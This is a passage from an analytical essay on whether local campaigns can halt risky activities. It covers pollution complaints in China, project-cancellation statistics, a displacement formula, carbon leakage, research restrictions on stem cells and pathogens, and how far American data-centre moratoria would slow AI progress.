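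Almost all the large plants already had the equipment to meet the limits, but they sometimes switched it off because it used a lot of energy and was expensive to run. The complaints seem to have made them use it more often. The flow of gas and water through the plants hardly changed, which suggests that they didn't cut production.

To check whether inspectors responded to the complaints by neglecting other plants, the researchers put 95 per cent of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Plants that received no complaints broke the limits about equally often in both sets of cities. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5 per cent lower where complaints covered more plants, although this estimate is rather uncertain. The test is incomplete because no city was free of complaints. It also provides little evidence on whether companies would move to escape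 a costly restriction, since most large companies already had the equipment to comply and the experiment lasted only eight months.

The experiment is strong evidence that public complaints can reduce pollution where there is already a legal limit, a meter to show violations and an official with some reason to act. Such an official is often missing. *‘Satisfactory performer’* (Jouppi, Morris and colleagues, 2026), an investigation of Formosa's operations in Texas, documents years of environmental violations and workplace accidents without meaningful discipline.

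The results also qualify Drexler's premise that a movement can halt research only where ordinary people hold power. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, but their complaints still changed what regulators did. But the government had invited such complaints, and the citizens were asking officials only to enforce existing rules. A campaign against a technology that the leadership considered vital would probably get a very different response.

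### How often campaigns stop a project

Scheidel and colleagues studied a much wider range of campaigns but did not run an experiment. They used the Environmental Justice Atlas, a database that academics and activists have been building since 2011. Each entry describes a conflict over a project, such as a mine, a dam or a waste dump.

| Type of campaign | Projects cancelled |
|---|---|
| All 2,743 conflicts | 11% |
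| Fewer than five forms of protest | 7% |
| Ten or more forms of protest | 16% |
| Lawsuits and formal objections to the environmental assessment | 15.5% |
| Began before the project went ahead | 17% |
| Early start, ten or more forms of protest, lawsuits and formal objections | 26.7% |

Lawsuits by themselves made no significant difference. Starting early probably helps because the company has spent less money and still needs more approvals. The campaign in Convent had nearly every advantage in the table, since Shintech had no valid permits and had not built its plant.

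These figures are weak evidence about what causes success. The atlas includes only documented conflicts that a contributor chose to enter, and it covers some regions thinly. A community with good lawyers and useful contacts may hear about a project sooner, try more tactics and also be more likely to win for other reasons. Companies may also have abandoned some projects that would have failed without any opposition. The highest figure comes from only 101 conflicts, so, allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 35 per cent. The figures don't show that an average campaign could more than double its chances by copying these tactics.

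The atlas also counts the cancellation of a particular project as a success, so a case like Shintech's would count as one in Convent, regardless of what the company built at Addis.

Drexler wrote that the suppression of local dangers had a "long, successful tradition". That seems too generous given a cancellation rate of 11 per cent, although the atlas probably leaves out many easy victories that never became serious conflicts. Many campaigns also achieved something short of cancellation. Scheidel and colleagues found that 12 per cent of conflicts led to environmental improvements and 10 per cent to a negotiated alternative, such as a different route for a pipeline. But opponents of the projects suffered physical violence in 18 per cent of conflicts, and at least one opponent was murdered in 13 per cent.

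### The conditions for success

A campaign is worthwhile for the residents if

p × (h − h′) > C,

where p is the chance of winning, h is the harm they suffer from the source, h′ is the harm they would still suffer after winning, and C is what the campaign costs them. If the company moves the plant, h′ includes any harm that still reaches them from the new site.

Suppose a factory does 100 units of harm to its neighbours, and would do them only 2 units from 40 miles away. A campaign with an 11 per cent chance of winning is worth about 11 units to them, even if the factory is certain to move there when they win. If the danger is global and the new site is no safer, the harm they suffer after the move, h′, is also 100, and the campaign is worth nothing to them apart from any delay.

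Five conditions make the sum more favourable:

1. The harm falls near the source. Each resident then has a lot to gain, and the people affected are few enough to organise.
2. The victims have a say where officials grant permission, which raises the chance of winning.
3. Stopping the source helps the victims even if the activity moves elsewhere.
4. People can see the harm and trace it to the source, so officials and courts have something to act on.
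5. Partial success counts, so campaigners can accept a filter or a smaller plant if they can't get a closure.

The third condition usually follows from the first, but not always. Shintech's new site is upstream of Convent, so anything the company discharges into the Mississippi there still flows past Convent, though very diluted.

| Condition | River discharge | Acid rain | Carbon dioxide | Dangerous research |
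|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls near the source | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly no |
| Victims have a say where officials grant permission | Usually | Only those in the emitting country | Only over their own country's emissions | Only those in the host country |
| Stopping the source helps even if it moves | Yes, unless it moves upstream | Yes, if it moves out of range | No | No, unless the new site is safer or the move causes a useful delay |
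| Harm is visible and attributable | Usually | Visible, but harder to trace | Not to any single source | Rarely before a disaster |
| Partial success counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

Acid rain meets the conditions less well than a polluted river does. Sulphur dioxide can travel hundreds of miles, as Buntaine and colleagues point out, so it is hard to trace the damage to a particular chimney, though distance from the source still gives some protection.

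Carbon dioxide doesn't meet the third condition at all, because a tonne of it causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. It largely meets the fifth, since each tonne avoided slightly reduces the damage, provided that the same amount isn't emitted elsewhere instead. A campaign against a coal power station can therefore help the climate even if most such campaigns fail, although people living near the station will benefit far more from the cleaner air.

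Local campaigns are least suited to stopping dangerous research. People who live near a virus laboratory have some reason to want it closed, because they would probably be among the first to catch anything that escaped. But if the virus could cause a pandemic, moving the laboratory to another continent might give them only a few weeks' extra warning. The danger is also hard to see. Drexler pointed out that dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible. Chinese regulators had hourly readings from every plant, but no instrument measures how close a laboratory is to causing a catastrophe. There might also be no small accident beforehand to prompt people to organize.

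How much a partial success helps depends on the danger. In the earlier example of ten risky laboratories, closing one lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from about 9.6 to 8.6 per cent. This benefits everyone on Earth, but the benefit disappears if the laboratory reopens abroad with the same precautions. A chimney filter might satisfy a factory's neighbours, but it would do nothing about this kind of risk.

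### What carries over to global dangers

The early steps of a pollution campaign transfer fairly well to campaigns against technological risks. Laboratories and the data centres that companies use for AI have fixed locations and neighbours, and usually need construction permits. People can organise against a project before construction starts, when it is easiest to stop. Delay costs the company money whatever the campaigners' motives are.

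Permits are of limited use against worldwide risks, because the officials who grant them mostly have to judge local effects such as noise, water use and air pollution. A zoning board may have no legal power to refuse a building on the grounds that the research inside could endanger the world. Campaigners can raise local objections instead, much as the Carville residents won on the question of alternative sites. But the company can then answer those objections by installing quieter fans, paying the neighbours or choosing a more remote site, and carry on with the research.

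The same tools can also work against global safety, because permit battles favour whoever can organise the neighbours, whose interests may not match the world's. Scheidel and colleagues give the example of a wind farm. Cancelling it may please the people who live beside it but worry those who want more renewable energy. A town could also block a laboratory that was developing vaccines.

This also causes trouble within a campaign. Residents who object to the noise or the traffic have won once the company moves to another county. Melancon's group promised to follow Shintech upriver, but most people have less reason to keep going after the nuisance has left. Activists who joined because of a global danger would have to start again at the new site, where their best local argument might no longer work, as Shintech's opponents found in Addis.

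## Displacement: what happens when the activity moves elsewhere

Shintech's move upriver was a case of displacement, because campaigners stopped an activity in one place and part of it reappeared in another. Economists call this leakage and have measured it in some detail for carbon emissions, but nobody has measured it nearly as well for dangerous research.

### When a local rule raises the world's risk

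Suppose a local rule removes an activity that adds A units of risk to the world. A share d of the activity reappears elsewhere, and each unit of it there is r times as dangerous. The rule takes away A and the move brings back A × d × r, so the world's risk changes by

A(dr − 1).

The rule reduces the world's risk if dr is less than 1 and backfires if dr is more than 1.

Suppose a country closes laboratories that account for 100 units of risk, and 60 per cent of the work restarts abroad in laboratories that are twice as dangerous. With A = 100, d = 0.6 and r = 2, total risk changes by 100 × (0.6 × 2 − 1), a net rise of 20 units.

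If the new laboratories are much more dangerous, even a little displacement cancels the benefit. When r is 10, the ban backfires if more than a tenth of the work reappears abroad. The ban can't backfire when r is 1 unless it creates more work abroad than it stops at home.

If the pollutant is local, the old neighbours gain almost as much when the whole factory reopens far away as they would if it closed for good, so d hardly matters to them. With these figures, however, the people around the new site would suffer 120 units. If the danger is global, the campaigners suffer from the extra 20 units like everyone else.

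The formula adds the risks, which is accurate enough when each one is small. In the earlier example of ten laboratories, if closing one has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a replacement twice as risky, the average yearly risk rises from about 9.6 to 9.7 per cent.

The formula also leaves out time. If the 100 units are a yearly risk and the work takes two years to restart abroad, the ban first prevents 200 units of risk. After that the world is worse off by 20 units a year, so it takes another ten years for the added risk to cancel that benefit. A ban that eventually increases risk could still be worthwhile if someone develops a vaccine or another defence in the meantime.

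Only work that the rule causes elsewhere counts towards d. A foreign laboratory that would have done the same experiments anyway adds nothing to it. This makes d hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

### Losing the lead without displacement

A country can lose its lead even if no activity moves elsewhere. A developer that is 12 months ahead of a rival working at its usual pace will lose half its lead if it stops for 6 months, and will end up 6 months behind if it stops for 18. In both cases d may be zero, because the rival is only doing what it would have done anyway.

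Displacement shrinks the lead further if the staff and money go to the rival. If they speed up the rival's work by a quarter, the rival makes seven and a half months' progress during a six-month stop, and the lead shrinks to four and a half months. The rival may also keep its new staff after the stop ends. But if the staff and money go to a friendly country, the lead may stay among allies even when d is high.

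Biological weapons illustrate the difference. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an AI Impacts essay otherwise optimistic about restraint, acknowledges that the Soviet Union then carried on developing them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Probably very little of this work had moved from the United States, because the Soviet programme began decades before Nixon's decision. The Americans gave up any lead they had, and a repressive state took it. The Soviet Union did not conquer anyone as a result, though germs are a far less decisive weapon than the machines Drexler had in mind.

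### Carbon markets

Carbon dioxide is a good test case for displacement because it does the same harm wherever it is released, and American power stations have to report their emissions.

Since 2009, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative has required power stations in a group of north-eastern US states to have an allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The states issue a limited number of allowances. Generators in Pennsylvania and Ohio didn't need them, and could sell electricity to the participating states over existing power lines.

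Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found that coal plants in the participating states generated less electricity while efficient gas plants in the surrounding region generated more. Stump (2025), in *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage*, reports their estimate that emissions fell by 8.8 million tons in the participating states and rose by 4.5 million in Pennsylvania and Ohio. About half of the cut was therefore offset, and this half is already the product dr because the estimate is for emissions. The gas plants emitted much less carbon than coal plants per unit of electricity, so r was below 1 and the programme still did some good.

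The same programme may now be backfiring in one region. Rudkevich and Tabors (2025), in *Summary Impact of RGGI on Electricity Prices and Generation Fleet Operation*, modelled the PJM electricity grid, which covers much of the eastern United States. Of the states they modelled, only Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey take part in the programme. An allowance price of $20 a ton adds about $8 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from an efficient gas plant, which is enough for coal plants in neighbouring states to undercut it.

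In the model, the programme reduces output from efficient gas plants by 8,220 gigawatt-hours in 2025, and coal and other fuel-burning plants generate 6,900 gigawatt-hours more. This makes d about 0.84. The replacement electricity emits a little over twice as much carbon per unit, so dr is about 1.8, and total emissions rise by 2.9 million tons. These figures come from a consultancy's simulation and depend on the allowance price, but they show that dr could plausibly exceed 1 in a real programme.

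They also show that wider membership doesn't always help. Without New Jersey, the programme raised emissions by only 0.2 million tons, because the gas plants that coal was replacing were in New Jersey. Yet the three states' own emissions fell by 46 per cent between 2009 and 2023, partly for other reasons, so voters who looked only at their own state's figures would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

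California has had a similar market since 2013, which also covers factories and refineries. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to plants in other states. But they raised emissions at their plants elsewhere by 29 per cent compared with companies that had no plants in California, and their total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent.

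Companies that could easily borrow showed no detectable response, inside or outside California. They could pay for allowances and keep every profitable plant running. Companies short of money have to choose between their plants, and a small extra cost in California can change that choice. They moved production mainly to similar existing plants with spare capacity, and more often to states that were nearby or had weaker rules. One oil company cut emissions at a large Californian refinery by 8 per cent over three years and increased them by more than 10 per cent at some of its largest refineries in other states, including Louisiana and Texas.

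Electricity was harder to deal with because California imports about a third of what it uses. The state therefore made importers pay for the emissions of the power they brought in. But a supplier could send California the output of a dam that had previously served another state, and supply that state with coal power instead. California's imports would then look cleaner even though every power station was running as before. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) compared a simulation of this market with estimates from power station records.

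| Programme | Method | Share of the cut in emissions that reappeared elsewhere (dr) |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern states, Fell and Maniloff | Estimated from plant records | About 50% |
| PJM grid in 2025, Rudkevich and Tabors | Simulation | About 180% |
| Californian electricity in 2013, Lo Prete and colleagues | Simulation | 96% |
| Californian electricity in 2013, Lo Prete and colleagues | Estimated from plant records | 41% to 218% |
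| Californian electricity in 2016, Lo Prete and colleagues | Simulation | 83% |
| Californian electricity in 2016, Lo Prete and colleagues | Estimated from plant records | 17% to 177% |

The Californian estimates are compatible with either a clear success or a clear failure, even though they are based on far better data than anyone has on dangerous research.

Displacement isn't always this large. *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021) cites a study by Naegele and Zaklan that found no evidence of leakage from European manufacturing after the European Union introduced its carbon market. This may be partly because the EU gave free allowances to industries likely to move. A European steelworks also can't shift its output to another continent as easily as an American utility can buy power from a neighboring state.

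### Limits on stem-cell research

Restrictions on research are closer to what Drexler had in mind. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists obtained the cells by destroying embryos a few days old. American scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

Some stem-cell researchers left the United States. Roger Pedersen, a prominent biologist in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge, England, in 2001 amid uncertainty over funding. But much of the research stayed, with funding from other sources. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard used private funds to create 17 new cell lines, which it shared with other laboratories, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research.

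Some work also stopped, at least for a while. Furman, Murray and Stern estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that American research in the field was 35 to 40 per cent below the level they would otherwise have expected. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came mainly from researchers at elite universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

The estimate measures how far American output fell short, not how much of that shortfall foreigners made up, so it doesn't give us d. Scientists first isolated these cells in 1998, so there was hardly any earlier trend to compare with. Britain and Singapore were investing in the field for their own reasons and would have published more anyway.

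People who thought it wrong to destroy embryos thought it just as wrong in Cambridge as in San Francisco. By their standard r was 1, so the limits probably did some good, but less with every laboratory that moved. In 2006 a team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, a technique that later made embryos unnecessary for much of the research. Some supporters of the American limits credited them with encouraging such alternatives. The limits may have helped, but the Japanese team might well have done the same work without them.

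### Limits on pathogen research

Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous are a better example of a global risk. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic.

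In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of them, later allowed roughly half to continue. A review procedure replaced the pause in December 2017, and both teams later received approval for new experiments.

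At least some research therefore stopped for about three years. It is unclear whether any of it moved. The pause also applied to NIH grants for foreign laboratories such as Fouchier's. A team in Harbin had already published comparable work on bird flu in 2013, so later experiments in China wouldn't prove that anything had moved. During the pause, NIH kept funding coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, through an American organisation, because it judged that the experiments didn't meet the definition of the paused research.

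There is no worldwide register of such experiments, and laboratories working in secret would not appear in one. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate d, let alone r, which would require knowing how likely each laboratory was to have an accident.

The restrictions have been much broader since May 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it to resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the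 new review procedures are in place.

The policy deals with displacement more directly than the 2014 pause did. It bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and allows funding for risky work elsewhere abroad only if the laboratory has adequate oversight. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences must also report privately funded experiments of the prohibited kind. A researcher who fails to report such work in a federally funded project can lose federal funding for up to five years.

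But under the policy, a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Stopping privately funded work would require new legislation, according to the policy itself. The policy also doesn't restrict most purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents. Foreign governments can still fund whatever research they like. If the work moves, it will probably go where the American government can see less of it.

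It is also uncertain how much danger the rules have removed (A in the formula). According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The article quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter regulation of high-risk work but thought the new policy could prove too lax or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy's purpose was to frighten people away from all research on infectious diseases.

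The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. If a suspended project posed little danger and would have led to a useful treatment, A is negative for that project. Stopping it makes the world less safe, and displacement undoes some of the damage.

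### Technologies that stayed undeveloped

If most restricted work simply moved, no technology could remain undeveloped for long unless somebody policed the whole world. Several have done so.

AI Impacts uses nuclear power as its main example. American regulators made new reactors so expensive that companies started almost none after the 1970s. The rules applied only in the United States, but reactor research seems to have slowed everywhere. China's experimental molten salt reactor follows one that operated at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. China's new pebble-bed reactor is based on a German one that first ran in 1967.

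According to the essay, this is because most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, which took a long time to acquire the right people, investors and habits. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't re-form in another country. Copying an existing technology is much easier, because the designs are available and everyone can see the benefits. Rules that prevent an invention are therefore more likely to work than rules that try to stop an existing technology from spreading.

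Nuclear power is weaker evidence than the essay suggests. Outside the United States, France built dozens of reactors in the same decades, and South Korea and China built many later. The stall mainly affected new designs. Regulation was not the only cause, since cheap gas and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also discouraged investment.

Human genetic modification is a clearer case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He was the only researcher known to have gone ahead with this, and a Chinese court sent him to prison, though many people would have expected China to welcome research that Western countries forbade.

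Governments have also given up weapons without a worldwide ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons meant to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. More than thirty states began or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most stopped before they had a bomb.

People probably underestimate how common such restraint is, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. But many of these projects ended because they looked expensive or unworkable, or because officials were fighting one another. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, but this is weak evidence about whether a country could give up something its rivals were using against it. The examples are evidence against the claim that someone will always carry on, though they don't show that a local campaign could have stopped a technology that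 was profitable and close to completion.

### What makes displacement high or low

Electricity generation moved elsewhere easily because power lines and spare generating capacity already existed. Fell and Maniloff found this leakage even though the allowances cost the power companies little. A biology laboratory is harder to move, particularly if it is built to contain dangerous viruses, because a new one can take years to build and license. However, an activity that depends on fixed equipment can still move if similar equipment is sitting idle elsewhere.

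A company that already owns a refinery has a strong reason to stay, but one that is still choosing a site can choose another, as Shintech did. This is a problem for campaigners because local campaigns are more likely to stop a project before it goes ahead, which is also when the company can move it most cheaply.

Staff can move more easily than buildings, although most people don't want to leave their homes and colleagues. The stem-cell limits drove away a few prominent scientists, but many more looked for another funder or changed the subject of their research. Displacement is likely to be higher if a rival country already has a good research centre that can offer researchers jobs.

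A large market can push d in either direction. If a rule restricts only production, customers inside the country will buy from abroad, and foreign producers will expand to supply them. If the rule also covers what can be sold in the country, a company can't avoid it by moving its factory. For example, a drug company that wants to sell to Americans has to satisfy American regulators wherever it does its research. California tried to cover imported electricity in a similar way, but suppliers could get around the rule by rearranging their contracts.

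The source of funding matters for the same reason. A government that funds much of the world's research in a field can impose conditions on foreign laboratories without a treaty. American rules on pathogens therefore influence research far beyond American jurisdiction, but that influence would shrink if other countries began to fund the work themselves.

Other governments may also copy a restriction. If a ban in one country leads another to close laboratories it would have kept open, d can be negative, in which case the world's risk falls by more than A. The new American policy encourages all countries to stop the experiments it prohibits. Countries may be more willing to stop if they share the fear behind the ban, as China apparently did with edited babies, than if they see a chance to overtake the United States.

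AI Impacts points out that people can do AI research remotely more easily than most other kinds, and that anyone with a copy of a finished system can send it abroad. Both should make d high. But the most advanced systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and only one or a few companies in the world can carry out some of the steps in making those chips. A rule aimed at researchers would therefore probably cause more displacement than one aimed at chip supply.

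## Blocking data centres to slow AI

Local campaigns have leverage over AI that they don't have over most research, because AI companies need buildings to house their specialised chips. A programmer can take a laptop to another country, but a company that wants to train one of the most advanced systems needs a campus of data centres that draws as much electricity as a city, and it needs several officials' permission to build and power it.

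Most people who campaign against data centres want to protect their own town. Some people who fear AI hope that these campaigns will also slow the technology everywhere. Whether they will depends on how much computing power they actually prevent from being built, and on how much AI progress relies on that computing power.

### Land, power and permits

Land is the easiest of the three to find. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but is best known for correcting false claims about data centres, points out that all data centre buildings in 2028 will together cover about as much land as Disney World.

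Power is harder to obtain. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. To take this power from the grid, a company needs the grid operator's approval. To generate it on site, usually from gas, it needs air-quality permits.

A campus planned for Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had trouble with nearly all of these. It belongs to Stargate, a programme to build data centres for the AI company OpenAI. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) used public filings to reconstruct what went wrong. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to investors and technology companies.

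The developers planned to run the campus on two gas plants. A plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution, so they asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the officials ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July.

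The developers then dropped the turbines and applied to use cleaner fuel cells. But these also run on gas, and the only planned pipeline had not been built. The State Land Office had refused to let it cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. The developers had meant to start operating in late 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

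None of these officials had to decide whether AI was dangerous. Opponents used rules on air pollution, public land and historic sites to delay the project by at least two years, although the developers also made mistakes, such as applying before they knew which turbines they could buy. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but often adds months to each approval.

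### Counting moratoria and blocked projects

A moratorium on data centres is usually a temporary halt to permits for new ones. Towns use the time to rewrite their building rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, advises them to take at least 180 days. Some halts lead to permanent rules. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500.

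By August 2026, at least one city or county in most American states had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Counts of local restrictions that autumn ranged from more than 300 to more than 500, probably because definitions differed. In the year to 4 November, voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). At least 17 measures were outright bans on large data centres (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*).

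Several state governments also acted in 2026.

| State | What happened | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | The governor vetoed a statewide ban in April | Companies had plans for less than 5 MW |
| New York | The governor ordered a moratorium of up to one year in July | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more |
| Texas | The governor froze grid connections in August, and the state froze environmental permits in September | The largest American market, with close to 30% of the capacity due in 2028 |
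| Oregon | The state extended a freeze on the use of state land to air and water permits in October | Until July 2027 |

New York's moratorium on data centres was the first statewide one, and its size threshold lets smaller data centres go ahead, such as those for hospitals, according to Tech Brew. Texas's freeze on grid connections matters far more for AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who ordered it, wanted an audit before connections resumed, and the grid operator aimed to file its report on 10 December. Filing the report won't automatically restart the permits.

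The best-known count of blocked projects comes from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs and sells reports on the political risks of building. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, about as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period, according to Fortune (2026).

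The $130 billion includes both projects that will never be built and projects that may open a few months late. Ars Technica's headline, *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026), describes them all as blocked. An earlier summary, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted blocked and delayed projects separately. Opponents had blocked $18 billion worth over two years and delayed $46 billion, so only 28 per cent of the total was blocked.

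Many of these projects might have failed even without opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers who announce enormous campuses before they have money, equipment or a customer. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was considering requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, nearly five times the state's record demand, and most of it for data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of the data centre demand as imaginary. A county that refuses to rezone a field for such a project adds to the count of blocked projects without reducing anyone's computing power.

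SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one in an October audit, described in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The audit covers about 21 GW of planned capacity in places with local moratoria. SemiAnalysis expects the moratoria to delay only three of the projects, totalling about 2.3 GW. Most of the others already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until the moratorium had expired. The audit excludes the freeze in Texas.

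I trust the audit more than the dollar total as a guide to AI progress because it assesses how each rule affects each project. However, SemiAnalysis has told its clients for months that the building boom will continue, and would be embarrassed to find otherwise. The audit also covers only projects that companies have already planned, so neither it nor the dollar total includes a developer who never applies because the neighbouring county has just passed a ban.

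### What the campaigners object to

Polls show wide opposition to data centres but seldom separate dislike of the buildings from fear of AI. In a July 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Respondents could have been worried about noise, electricity bills or the possibility that AI will end the world.

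A poll by the news site Heatmap is more useful because it let opponents explain their reasons in their own words. Masley reports that very few expressed anything like a worry about dangerous AI. Data Center Watch's earlier summary also found mostly local motives, especially higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space.

These answers probably understate how much AI itself matters. People tend to answer an open question with the first reason they think of, and someone who already distrusts AI companies may be quicker to believe that a data centre will drain the local wells. Even so, the polls are evidence against the idea that voters are demanding a halt to AI.

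The motives of national politicians are harder to separate. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data centre construction nationwide. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* observes that Sanders's statement begins with the environment and electricity prices, then turns to jobs, and mentions AI safety last. It also objects that Sanders cited Denver's moratorium as support, although Denver acted because of land use and electricity. But in an earlier video about the bill, Sanders talked mainly about what AI would do to society.

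Campaigners' motives affect what they will accept. Before the November elections, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) looked at 20 candidates for governor in the states where companies plan to build the most. Nine wanted a pause, and the other eleven wanted conditions, such as making developers pay for new power lines or publish their water use. Developers can meet these conditions and keep building. Some already offer credits towards household electricity bills, which may satisfy residents worried about the cost.

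### How much time a ban buys

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has estimated that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, or about 0.1 per cent of a year. Masley, who cites the estimate, adds that it assumes companies build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere.

Masley gives only the result. The calculation below is one way to arrive at a similar number, and Narayanan may have used quite different inputs. If new computing capacity arrives at a steady rate, a world that loses 1 per cent of a year's additions falls about 1 per cent of a year behind. The delay in years is then roughly

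s × u × b × c × (1 − d),

where s is the state's share of new American capacity, u is the American share of the world's new capacity, b is the fraction of planned capacity that the ban really stops for a year, c is the fraction of AI progress that depends on new capacity, and d is displacement, the share that companies build elsewhere.

An average state has a fiftieth of American additions, so s is 0.02. SemiAnalysis expects about 38 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2027, and Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect about 50 GW worldwide, so u is about 0.75. In the audit of local moratoria, b was 2.3 out of 21, or 0.11. Nobody knows c, because researchers also improve AI by finding better methods, and they need computers to test those methods. A half is a reasonable guess. With d at zero, as Narayanan assumed, the delay is

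0.02 × 0.75 × 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.000825 years, or about 7 hours.

A statewide ban might stop much more than 11 per cent of a state's planned capacity, since developers can't avoid it by moving to the next county. But in a state with only a tenth of the average capacity, even a complete ban would stop nearly the same amount as an 11 per cent reduction in an average state. The effect depends most on which state acts and how complete the ban is.

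| What a one-year ban stops | Share of new US capacity | Delay to AI, with no displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Everything planned in Maine | 0.013% | 26 minutes |
| 11% of the capacity in an average state | 0.22% | 7 hours |
| Everything in an average state | 2% | 3 days |
| The 2.3 GW that local moratoria are likely to delay | 6% | 8 days |
| The quarter of 2027 capacity that companies have not started building | 25% | 5 weeks |
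| Everything in Texas | 30% | 6 weeks |
| Everything in the states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause | 48% | 9 weeks |
| Everything due in the whole country in one year | 100% | 4½ months |

The shares for Texas and for the states with candidates who wanted a pause come from Barkin and colleagues' forecast for 2028, when they expect the US to add 62.2 GW. The other shares come from their forecast for 2027. All the delays in the table would double if progress depended entirely on new capacity, and halve if companies built half the blocked capacity elsewhere.

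Narayanan's estimate looks plausible for one ordinary state, but it doesn't apply to Texas or to a national ban. Barkin and colleagues found that about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest states was already under construction, so a national ban on starting new buildings would do little in its first year and much more in its second.

If the ban lasted several years, the simple formula would probably understate the effect. Researchers can do a lot with the computers they already have, but they would eventually run out of experiments that fit on them. A ban that began later would achieve less, because companies would already have more computers. A fixed amount of blocked capacity also becomes a smaller share of new capacity every year. SemiAnalysis expects American additions to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, so 2.3 GW would fall from 6 per cent of additions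 in 2027 to less than 3 per cent in 2030.

The formula also wrongly treats buildings as the only thing in short supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could shift to chips. If companies have more finished buildings than chips to put in them, closing a building site would not cause a delay.

### Blocking a frontier training site

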